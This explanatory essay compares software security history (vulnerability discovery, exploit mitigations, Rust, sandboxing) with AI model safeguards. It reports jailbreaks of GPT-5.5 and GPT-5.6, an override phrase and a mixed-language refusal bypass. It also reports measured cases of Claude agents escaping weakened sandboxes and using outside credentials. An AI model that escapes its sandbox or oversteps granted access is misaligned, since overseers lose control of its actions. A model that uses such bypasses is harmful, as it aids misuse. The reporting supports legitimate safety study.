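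The Moody's data date from February 2026 and so miss most of that year's surge in reported flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Since the total doubled, a steady share means that attackers exploited about twice as many flaws.

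Each of these reports still needs as much work as before. Krebs on Security (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Smaller projects could not keep up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger found 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about but not yet marked as fixed. Some of those had presumably been reported only recently, but for these programs the bottleneck had clearly moved from finding flaws to repairing them.

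### Whether fixing flaws uses up the supply

All this effort makes sense if each repair leaves noticeably fewer flaws for attackers to find. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that repairs do this. Rescorla argued that publishing a flaw along with its patch hurts customers who are slow to install the patch, because attackers then know about the flaw. It helps customers only if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw themselves. If a program contains thousands of flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find any particular one next, and removing it barely changes the total. Publication could then do more harm than good.

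Rescorla tested this on four operating systems with a US government database of vulnerabilities: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If people were using up the supply of vulnerabilities, discoveries in each system should have become rarer as it aged. He found no clear evidence of such a decline.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reached a different result with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. The study covered 15 releases over seven and a half years. For each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, Ozment and Schechter used the project's records to find out when the faulty code had entered the system. Of these, 62% were "foundational", meaning they were already present in the first release studied. Dating the flaws this way let the researchers follow a fixed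 stock of old ones without confusing them with new ones.

The number of undiscovered foundational flaws was falling. According to the study's statistical model, reports of foundational flaws slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42. The model also implied that people had found about two-thirds of these flaws by the end of the study. The work was slow, and finding the first half of the flaws reported during the study took more than two and a half years.

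OpenBSD is a favorable case. Ozment and Schechter also counted reports without measuring the hours people spent searching, so part of the decline may be due to less searching. New code kept adding flaws, which made up 38% of the total. Fixing probably does use up the flaws in old code, at least in a carefully maintained system, but a product can still have just as many flaws if its makers keep adding code.

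The surge of 2026 fits Rescorla's picture of a very large supply of flaws, because AI found large numbers that decades of human searching had missed, so an estimate that two-thirds of the flaws are gone can only refer to those people could find with the methods they had. But the surge weakens the other half of Rescorla's argument. Attackers and defenders now use similar models, which probably lead them to many of the same flaws, so when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker may well find it soon afterward. Fixing it is therefore more valuable than it was in 2005, provided that customers install the fix.

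### Repairing the safeguards of an AI model

When AI developers repair the safeguards of a hosted model, they have two advantages that Microsoft lacked in 2017. They make the repair on their own servers, so every user gets the new version with the next request, and hospitals and other users don't have to install anything. Developers can't update models that people have downloaded this way. Attackers also can't compare the old classifier of a hosted model with the new one, because neither leaves the developer's computers. They can only send requests and see what gets through.

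Repairs to a safeguard classifier are less dependable than software patches. In the memory example of Brumley and colleagues, the patch compares two numbers and stops all three dangerous values, whoever sends them. A programmer could have mistakenly put the check only on the path for even numbers, but a colleague reading the code would have a good chance of noticing. Developers usually repair a classifier by training it on examples of the bypass. This makes it more likely to catch similar requests, but nobody can tell from its parameters which other phrasings it will miss, so the only way to find out is to try them.

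The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, left every customer without the model for almost three weeks. Withdrawing a hosted model is a very blunt measure, but being able to do it in an emergency is an advantage that Microsoft lacks with Windows, which it cannot switch off on every computer while it writes a patch.

Anthropic reports that in over 99% of cases, the classifier it trained during the suspension blocks the technique Amazon had found, and that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A correct patch for a buffer overflow barely inconveniences honest users, but this fix made the product worse for some of them, and customers will complain or leave if a developer does that too often.

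Anthropic had planned for some bypasses by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It says the June bypass was of this kind. It tested eight other models, some much weaker, on the one piece of exploit code in the report, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

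Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could obtain it

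Software companies have long rated vulnerabilities in a similar way. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Those ratings were calibrated to human attackers, and Mythos Preview found crashing inputs for 13 of the 14 and produced a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". Scores for the effort a jailbreak requires could become outdated for the same reason once models write the prompts.

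OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a better test of whether repairs last, because outside experts attacked its safeguards repeatedly. *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, calls the safeguards the company's strongest to date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI made several updates in response, but the institute could not establish how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

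For the next model, OpenAI put far more effort into finding holes before release. *GPT-5.6*, the document for that model, reports that the company used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also added layers of protection. According to the security firm NeuralTrust, one of them monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and pauses the answer if harmful content seems to be coming, so that a second check can determine whether it should continue.

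The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. According to Penligent, another security firm, OpenAI then reproduced the specific attacks the institute reported and took measures against them, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI is still searching for jailbreaks now that the model is in use, which is sensible because it can deploy any new fix immediately. To tell whether the fixes are leaving fewer jailbreaks to find, someone would have to study jailbreaks the way Ozment and Schechter studied vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, preferably also recording how long the testers searched. The few figures available are not encouraging. Experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5, and after all the additional work on GPT-5.6, some of the jailbreaks still took them only hours.

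## Exploit mitigations and memory-safe languages

Patches only fix flaws that someone has already found, so in the late 1990s software makers began adding exploit mitigations to protect against undiscovered ones. Later, some moved to programming languages that rule out memory errors, the most dangerous kind of bug, in which a program reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) examines 380 zero-day attacks that Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, recorded between 2014 and 2025, and attributes almost 71% of them to memory corruption.

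### Why memory errors give attackers control

The buffer overflow is the best-known memory error. Another common one is use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory but keeps its address. The system then reuses that memory for something else. If the program later uses the old address, it reads different contents, possibly supplied by an attacker.

Such mistakes are dangerous because a computer stores a program's instructions, its internal records and the data it receives from untrusted sources in the same memory. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a failure to separate data that users may change from data the program needs for its own operation, such as the return address. Attackers can often build on a bug that writes only a few stray bytes until they can read and write memory anywhere in the program.

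*Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Apple's 2025 account of its newest protection, adds that memory errors are largely interchangeable, so an attacker can usually switch to another when one is patched. Mitigations are useful because they block a step that many exploits share, even when those exploits start from different bugs.

### Canaries, non-executable memory and randomization

In the earlier example, an attacker sends 200 bytes that overflow a buffer and make the return address point to instructions in the same message.

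A stack canary is a random number that the program places between the buffer and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary too. The program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if the number has changed. Attackers responded by overwriting other stored addresses that no canary protected, or by finding a second bug that revealed the canary so they could write it back unchanged.

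Non-executable memory stops the processor from running instructions that arrived in a message. The system lets a program write to a page of memory or run instructions from it, but not both. Attackers responded by using instructions already in memory. Unix programs load a standard library that includes a function for running any command, and an attacker could replace the return address with the address of that function. Later exploits strung together many short fragments of existing code.

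These attacks work only if the attacker knows where the existing code is. Address randomization therefore puts the library and other parts of a program in different places each time the program starts. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how much this helped. They added an overflow modeled on one in an Oracle product to the Apache web server on a Linux machine.

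The library's position on that machine had 16 random bits, so there were 65,536 possibilities. When an Apache process crashed, the server started another with the same layout, so the researchers could try the positions in order. Each attempt replaced the return address with a guess at the location of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process immediately, and the right one made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The researchers could then calculate the location of everything else in the library, because the distances within it never change.

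With n random bits, trying the positions in order takes (2ⁿ + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 33,000 for 16 bits. In ten trials the attack took 29 to 810 seconds, with an average of 216. Each added bit doubles the number of positions and therefore the average time. The table estimates the average time for other amounts of randomness, using the measured rate of about 150 guesses a second.

| Random bits | Average guesses | Average time |
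|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | Under 1 second |
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes |
| 17 | 65,536 | 7.2 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

Windows Vista uses 8 bits to randomize a program's position in memory, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. A 32-bit Linux machine could use at most 20 bits for randomization without major changes, while a 64-bit machine has at least 40 available.

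Moving the library after every guess helps little. The attacker can no longer rule out positions already tried, but that only raises the average from about 33,000 guesses to about 66,000, the same as adding one bit of randomness. Shacham and colleagues also doubted that monitoring for crashes would solve the problem. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone can take a site offline by crashing its server on purpose. If it blocks the sender, the attacker can send each guess from a different hijacked computer.

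On 64-bit machines, guessing an address became impractical, so attackers looked for a second bug that would leak one. This is one reason modern exploits usually chain several vulnerabilities together.

### Control-flow integrity and memory tagging

Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can jump, even if the attacker knows every address. When a program looks up a jump's destination in memory, the compiler has already worked out the legitimate destinations and added a check that the jump goes to one of them. Apple's phone chips have had a related hardware technique, pointer authentication, since 2018. The processor attaches a cryptographic signature to a pointer (a stored memory address), and if someone alters the pointer, it no longer matches its signature.

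Apple acknowledges that its first version had a timing leak that could let an attacker work out a valid signature. Attackers can also avoid the checks altogether with a data-only attack. This changes data the program relies on, such as the record of whether a user is an administrator, without altering any jumps.

Hardware memory tagging acts earlier, at the faulty access. The allocator, the routine that hands out memory, gives each block a secret tag that differs from those of neighboring blocks. A program has to present the right tag to use a block. When an overflow runs into the next block, the tags don't match and the processor stops the access. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, which catches use-after-free errors.

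Arm, which designs the processor architecture used in most phones, published a tagging specification in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple considered it too weak to use as a defense. One mode reported a bad access only after a delay, during which an attacker could act, and the hardware did not check accesses to untagged memory. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version, released in 2022.

Apple built this version into the iPhone 17 in September 2025 under the name Memory Integrity Enforcement. It combines the tags with allocators that keep different types of data apart and measures to stop the tags from leaking. It is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other processes. The work took five years, and Apple gave up chip area, processor speed and memory for it.

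Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware makers had used in real attacks on iPhones, but could not get any of them to work, even by substituting new bugs. The tag-based protection still misses a few errors, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block, because it touches only memory with the same tag.

In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit to survive the protection on a Mac. Its researchers found the bugs on April 25 with the help of Claude Mythos Preview and had a working exploit by May 1, though Apple had spent five years building the protection. Calif says that getting past it also took human expertise. The exploit is a data-only attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. The attacker must already be running programs on the Mac, so this doesn't show that anyone can break into an iPhone from outside.

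AI has also made the older mitigations easier to overcome. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an exploit that the model wrote on its own for the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, a Unix system. The exploit chained 20 fragments of existing code and spread them over several network packets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports a test on 898 known flaws, with the mitigations switched off and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. A second test used the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, with the engine's internal sandbox on. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine through 21 of 41 flaws.

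These are Anthropic's figures for its own model, but the research group Epoch AI also judged the model a major advance in exploit development. Mitigations that mainly make exploits laborious are less useful when AI can do the work. But guessing the address of a library with 40 randomized address bits still takes about 550 billion tries on average, however skilled the attacker, unless another bug leaks the address.

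### What exploit prices show

Published prices suggest that exploits have become more expensive to make, as they should if mitigations work. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) cites 2012 listings of $100,000 to $250,000 for an iPhone exploit and $30,000 to $60,000 for an Android one. In 2015 Zerodium, a broker that buys exploits to resell, offered $1 million for a way to take remote control of the latest iPhones, although Fortune (2015) could not rule out a publicity stunt.

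By 2024 a rival broker, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android ones. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites people in the trade who say prices rose because the work has become more complex and takes longer.

A rise of at least twentyfold in 12 years is hard to dismiss, but most of these prices are offers, and few actual sales are public. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation of court records, leaks and press reports, estimates that brokers usually pay 30–70% of the advertised maximum. It also lists the case of a manager at an American defense contractor who stole eight exploits and sold them to the Russian broker Operation Zero for $1.3 million in total. The broker was advertising up to $20 million for a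 complete attack on a phone. The stolen exploits may have been less valuable, and a thief may accept a low price, so this sale does not show what the $20 million exploit would sell for.

Supply and demand also move prices. In 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for one type of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million because, its founder said, iPhone exploits had "flooded" the market (9to5Mac, 2019). The director of Crowdfense agreed that there were more of them but told Vice that not all were good enough for intelligence agencies. That year Android exploits became more expensive than iPhone ones for the first time, which CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) tentatively attributes to better security on Android. In 2023, according to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero cited high demand when it raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million, although phones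 had certainly not become a hundred times harder to break into.

Pesoli and colleagues point out that buyers pay for an exclusive, working capability, not a bug. A high price therefore doesn't show how many bugs remain or whether there are other ways in. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* finds that brokers pay much less for flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet. An attacker who cannot afford to break into an executive's phone may get the same documents through the company's network.

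### How a memory-safe language removes the error

These mitigations leave the bug in the program, whereas a memory-safe language stops the programmer from creating it. Suppose a program has a list of 100 numbers, in positions 0 to 99, and tries to write to position 100. In C, the program overwrites whatever comes next in memory. In Java, Python or Go, it compares the position with the length of the list and stops with an error. These languages also prevent use-after-free by keeping each piece of memory as long as anything in the program refers to it.

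That bookkeeping takes time while the program runs, which is awkward for an operating system. Rust, a newer language, avoids most of this work at run time because its compiler checks in advance that no reference can outlive the memory it points to, and rejects any program that fails. The compiler also inserts length checks where it cannot prove in advance that an access is safe. The attacker's 200 bytes can then cause an error at worst, even if the programmer forgot to check the length of the name.

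Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), and to below 20% in 2025, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The number of memory errors also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so the lower share isn't only due to an increase in other kinds of flaw.

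The difference in vulnerability density is even larger. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a tiny sample, and Google is assessing its own strategy, but the gap is so wide that these caveats hardly matter. Even if the Rust code had nine more undiscovered flaws, its density would be 500 times lower than that of the C and C++ code.

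Rust also made programmers' work easier. Google rolled back medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and reviewing Rust code took about 25% less time. Rust offered a strong guarantee about one class of bugs without the delays common in the verified kernel projects of the 1980s.

### Why safe new code was enough

Most of Android was still in C and C++ in 2024, and Google had rewritten little of it. The strategy worked because flaws become less common as code ages, as Ozment and Schechter had found in OpenBSD. If a flaw survives for L years on average and people remove flaws at a constant proportional rate, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/L). Google used an average of 2.5 years in a simulation of a system like Android, which leaves e⁻² of the flaws after five years, or about one in 7.4. A wider study of open-source software found longer lifetimes,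 which would leave about one in 3.4 after the same five years.

New code therefore contains a disproportionate share of the flaws. If programmers write it in a safe language, they add few new memory errors while the old ones gradually disappear. In the simulation, the amount of code doubled every six years and programmers took ten years to switch languages. By the end, memory errors had fallen sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

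The formula leaves out flaws that people missed until AI found them. Carlini and colleagues report that in 2026 Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines over the network. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, video software that researchers had tested heavily for years. Old code may contain more flaws than the curve predicts, so rewriting the most exposed parts could be worth more than Google assumed.

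### The flaws that remain

Some code has to handle raw memory, for instance to control hardware. Rust allows this in blocks that the programmer marks "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Android's one near miss, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow caused by unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads image files. Google fixed it before any public release.

An older kind of protection would have stopped attackers from exploiting the overflow anyway. Android's standard memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with pages that programs cannot access, so the overflow caused a crash before it could corrupt anything. Google recommends keeping such mitigations alongside Rust and is still trying to make Scudo mandatory for all phone makers.

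Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in another unsafe block, this one in a finished product. The software is written in a memory-safe language and isolates the virtual machines on a shared computer from each other. A hostile virtual machine could write to memory outside its own area, although Mythos Preview could not turn this into a working exploit.

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors, though Google says memory errors tend to be more severe. Schneier (2026) describes a non-memory flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash, where a check on transactions did not enforce the rule it appeared to enforce, so an attacker could have created coins from nothing. Every memory access in such a program can be legal, because the mistake is in the rule the programmer wrote.

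### Jailbreaks compared with memory errors

Williams-King and colleagues argue that AI developers are still at the stage of patching one memory bug at a time. Attackers look for wordings that the examples used in refusal training missed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused in both English and Japanese to explain which tools are needed to break into a car. When the researchers asked in Japanese for an answer in English, the model suggested a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver. They suspect that the training examples never mixed the two languages. A developer could add examples that do, but there are many other mixtures to cover.

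They see the same underlying weakness in both fields, the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. A model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of words. They report that for 22 months from September 2022, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defenses.

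Randomization and tagging clearly made memory exploits harder to develop. The claim that no effective defense has survived further scrutiny by attackers is too pessimistic, because it is true only if "effective" means unbreakable. Patches to a model's safeguards could also be worth having, even if attackers keep finding ways around them.

A strict boundary between instructions and data would help against prompt injection, in which hostile text in an email or web page takes over a model working for someone else. It would do much less against misuse. When a user asks for help making a biological weapon, the request comes from someone whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

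To remove a whole class of misuse, a developer would have to make the harmful result impossible to produce. The developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data or restrict the output. An airline's assistant that can only choose among fifty fixed actions, such as changing a seat, cannot write an exploit however cleverly someone asks. Restricting the output is probably the closest equivalent to using a memory-safe language, but it limits the system far more. A programmer can write almost any program in Rust, whereas the airline's assistant has lost most of what makes a general model useful.

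Williams-King and colleagues prefer mathematical guarantees. In one version, the model would supply a proof that a proposed action is harmless, and a simple program would check the proof. They admit that the theorem would have to cover things like human intentions, which are hard to formalize. Some of the research they cite aims instead to estimate an upper bound on the probability of harm, but the bound still depends on how harm is defined.

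Memory safety is defined exactly enough for a computer to check every memory access. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that does this, and when they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, all of them were genuine. Nobody can build an equally reliable tool for detecting harmful help from an AI, because the harm depends on what the reader does next, which can't be determined from the text. For example, the same explanation of a flaw in a pump controller could help an engineer fix it or a saboteur exploit it.

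A program made entirely of memory-safe parts is memory-safe, but individually harmless answers from AI models can be harmful when combined. Someone can divide a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, put them to several models, and assemble the results.

AI developers may not be able to follow Android's gradual approach either. Google could leave old code in place while its flaws became fewer, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may comply with prompts that the old one refused.

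Exact rules are easier to write for what an AI agent does than for what it tells people. A system can check that an agent connects only to computers on an approved list, much as Anderson's reference monitor used a table of permissions. But if the agent gives a user an exploit, the system cannot check whether the user will run it on a test machine or on someone else's water pumps.

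## Sandboxing and privilege separation

Exploit mitigations and memory-safe languages make it harder to take over a program. Sandboxing limits what the program can reach, on the assumption that an attacker will take it over anyway. A sandboxed photo viewer can open the picture the user chose but not the user's tax records, so an attacker who hijacks it with a malformed picture gains very little.

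Some programs need broad privileges for a small part of their work, and a sandbox around the whole program would block that part. Privilege separation splits such a program into a large part that handles untrusted data without privileges and a small part that holds the privileges and carries out a short list of requests from the large part.

### OpenSSH's monitor and worker

OpenSSH is software for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server used to keep superuser privileges, the highest on a Unix machine, throughout each connection. It needed them for only a few tasks, such as proving the machine's identity with a secret key, but a bug anywhere in the server could give an attacker control of the whole machine without logging in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged worker.

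The worker handles everything that arrives over the network. Until the user logs in, it runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory instead of the file system. It cannot read the secret key, so when it needs a signature, it sends the data to the monitor, which holds the key and returns the signature.

The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, and it will sign only once. It then accepts a user name, followed by attempts to prove the user's identity. If any other request arrives, the monitor shuts down. After a successful attempt, it starts a new worker with that user's ordinary privileges. An attacker who hijacks the worker before login can still open network connections from the machine, but can do little else.

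After the split, 67.7% of the code ran without special privileges, counting the libraries that OpenSSH relies on. If bugs were spread evenly, about two-thirds of them would no longer give an attacker control of the machine. The design would have contained all five of the past flaws that Provos and colleagues examined, though five is a small sample. One was in a compression library written by other people, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Some were discovered only after the team had built the design, so the team could not have tailored it to them.

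Privilege separation required changing about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000, and it had no noticeable effect on speed. OpenSSH later made it mandatory.

### Chrome's renderer and broker

In 2008 most browsers still ran as a single program with all the user's privileges, even though they routinely processed files from untrusted sources. Barth, Jackson and Reis describe in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* how Google's Chrome divided the work. (Chromium is the open-source project on which Chrome is built.) A renderer interprets web pages and runs the programs embedded in them inside a sandbox. A privileged browser process handles files, stored passwords and the network on the renderer's behalf.

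To show a website's icon, the browser process downloads the image but has a renderer decode it into plain pixels, because image decoders have a long history of flaws. When a user picks a file to upload, the browser process treats the choice as permission to give the renderer access to that file and no others.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took the 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in one year and worked out where each would have been in Chrome. They placed 87 in the renderer. The sandbox was mainly meant for the 54 flaws that let attackers run their own code, and it would have contained 38 of them, or 70%. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and five could not be classified. Eight of the 11 came from passing unchecked input to the operating system. A bigger sandbox would not have helped with those, because some part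 of the browser eventually has to pass that input on.

"Contained" meant only that the attacker could not install malware, record keystrokes in other programs or read the user's files. A hijacked renderer could still read the cookies and saved passwords for every website, including email and banking sites.

Google's remedy was site isolation, which it launched on desktop computers in 2018. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that each renderer now handles pages from only one site, even when a page contains a frame from another site. The browser process refuses a renderer's requests for a different site's data. Between 2014 and 2018, people reported 94 Chrome bugs that let one site read another's content, and site isolation blocks this type of attack by design, with exceptions such as images and video. Reports of such bugs fell from nine in the six months before the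 launch to two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and some bug hunters may have moved on to other targets.

Chrome's site isolation was a much bigger job than splitting OpenSSH. It took five years and about 450,000 new or changed lines of code, and it raised the browser's memory use by 9–13%. Memory is scarcer on phones, and when site isolation reached Android in 2019, it covered only sites where users enter passwords, according to Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). TechSpot's *Google says 70 percent of serious security bugs are memory safety issues* reports that by 2020 Google's engineers thought they were reaching the limits of sandboxing and site isolation.

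### Why attackers need a chain

Suppose an attacker wants the files of someone who uses Chrome. A flaw in the image decoder gives the attacker control of a renderer, but the renderer runs in a sandbox and the files are outside it. To escape, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the browser process or in the operating system. If the renderer exploit costs $200,000 to develop and the escape costs $300,000 (both figures are invented), the sandbox raises the cost of getting the files from $200,000 to $500,000.

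The chain also breaks more easily than a single exploit. If Google patches the image decoder, the attack stops working even though the sandbox escape still works, and the attacker has to spend another $200,000 to replace the renderer exploit. Suppose that patches arrive at random and independently, and that each exploit survives for a year on average. The chain then survives for only about six months on average, because either patch breaks it. Keeping it working costs $500,000 a year, compared with $200,000 for the renderer exploit alone.

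A well-funded attacker can keep a spare renderer exploit and resume the same day the first one is patched. Spare sandbox escapes are probably harder to find, since Barth and colleagues counted 38 code-execution flaws in renderers and only 11 in the privileged part of the browser. Patching an escape therefore tends to set attackers back more than patching a renderer flaw. When Claude Mythos Preview took over Chrome's JavaScript engine through 21 known flaws, each exploit supplied only the renderer half of an attack chain, which would also need a sandbox escape.

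### Phones and virtual machines

Phones put every app in a sandbox. Android gives each app its own user account, so the kernel separates two apps much as it separates two people sharing a Unix machine. An app has to request access to the camera, the contacts or the user's location. iPhones confine apps in a similar way. On a traditional desktop computer, by contrast, a game can usually read every document its player can.

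A hypervisor runs each operating system, called a guest, in its own virtual machine, isolated from the others. Digital's cancelled VAX kernel was the same kind of layer. An attacker who takes over a guest's kernel is still confined to that guest. Cloud companies use hypervisors to rent one computer to several customers, and hypervisors became a huge business once an A1 rating was no longer required.

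Isolation this strong can block things users want to do. VMware once offered a version of Firefox that ran inside a virtual machine. Barth and colleagues point out that the virtual machine kept the browser from accessing any of the user's files, including photos the user wanted to upload.

### Where sandboxes fail

Ordinary sandboxes all rely on the kernel beneath them. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (Lim, Eyers and colleagues, 2024) measured Linux at about 24 million lines, 98% of them in C, although any one machine uses only part of that code. A flaw in the part it does use, even in a Wi-Fi driver, can defeat every sandbox on the machine. For example, an attacker in a hijacked renderer who can reach a kernel flaw doesn't need to attack the browser process. Provos and colleagues assumed that the kernel's interface was secure.

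Virtual machines reduce this problem because a hypervisor can be much smaller than a kernel. Xen, a hypervisor many cloud companies have used, is about ten times the size of seL4 (Heiser, *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security*, 2018), but still a couple of hundred times smaller than Linux. Hypervisors have flaws too, such as the one Mythos Preview found in a memory-safe product. Lim and colleagues would rather divide existing kernels into compartments, which researchers have studied for more than two decades, but frequent switching between compartments has slowed the machine down.

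Overly broad permissions can make a sandbox useless. Early Chrome ran plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox with all the user's privileges, because many websites would otherwise have stopped working. An attacker with a Flash exploit therefore didn't need to escape the sandbox. A compromised renderer could also read and change everything on many USB sticks, because their file system had no access controls for Windows to check. On a phone, a user can let a flashlight app read their contacts with one tap, which removes the sandbox's protection for that data.

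Hardware can leak data without any bug in the software. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. By timing its own memory accesses, a hostile program can work out what is in the cache and infer data it isn't allowed to read. In January 2018, researchers published two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, and showed that a program in a web page could carry them out.

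Browser makers first responded by making clocks less precise, but attackers could build other clocks or amplify the signal. Changes to the JavaScript compiler slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed some variants of the attack. Google decided that the best protection was to keep other sites' data out of the attacker's process, which site isolation was already about to do. Reis and colleagues leave it to the makers of operating systems and processors to stop leaks between processes or from the kernel. Site isolation also created a small leak. In *Timing-Based Browsing Privacy Vulnerabilities Via Site Isolation*, Jin, Kong and colleagues demonstrated a timing attack that reveals which sites from a chosen list a user has open.

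### A small core without the proof

OpenSSH's monitor resembles the reference monitor Anderson described. The worker cannot tamper with it, every privileged operation goes through it, and it checks each request against a table of what the worker may do at that stage. The monitor is only about 900 lines long. All the privileged code together comes to 8,391 lines, about the size of seL4's first verified version, so a proof of that code would have been conceivable, though it would have taken a great deal of work. Nobody produced one, and it would not have covered the Unix kernel underneath.

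Chrome is much further from Anderson's ideal. In 2008 its browser process had about 700,000 lines of code, far more than GCOS, a system Anderson had considered too big to analyze. Google has since moved more work out of this privileged process. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, written for AI agents that look for bugs in the browser, lists separate processes for graphics and the network.

Commercial software therefore adopted the kernel advocates' architecture, in which most code has little power and a smaller core checks its requests, but not their mathematical proofs. Provos and colleagues compared their own design to a microkernel. Without a proof, the makers of such a core have to find its flaws by attacking it, so they are back to penetrate and patch. But they have less code to attack, and a flaw in the rest of the program is no longer a disaster by itself.

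### Sandboxes for AI agents

Like a browser renderer, an AI agent that runs commands and edits files needs a sandbox because it reads text from strangers who may try to hijack it. But an agent, unlike an image decoder, may also leave its sandbox without any attacker's involvement, because something outside would help it finish its task.

Anthropic measured how often its models escaped sandboxes that it had weakened on purpose. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. They misused what they found in only 0.6–1.6% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). Another November figure is how often a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, which was 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2,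 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The measures differ, so the 3.1% does not contradict the range of a fifth to a third.

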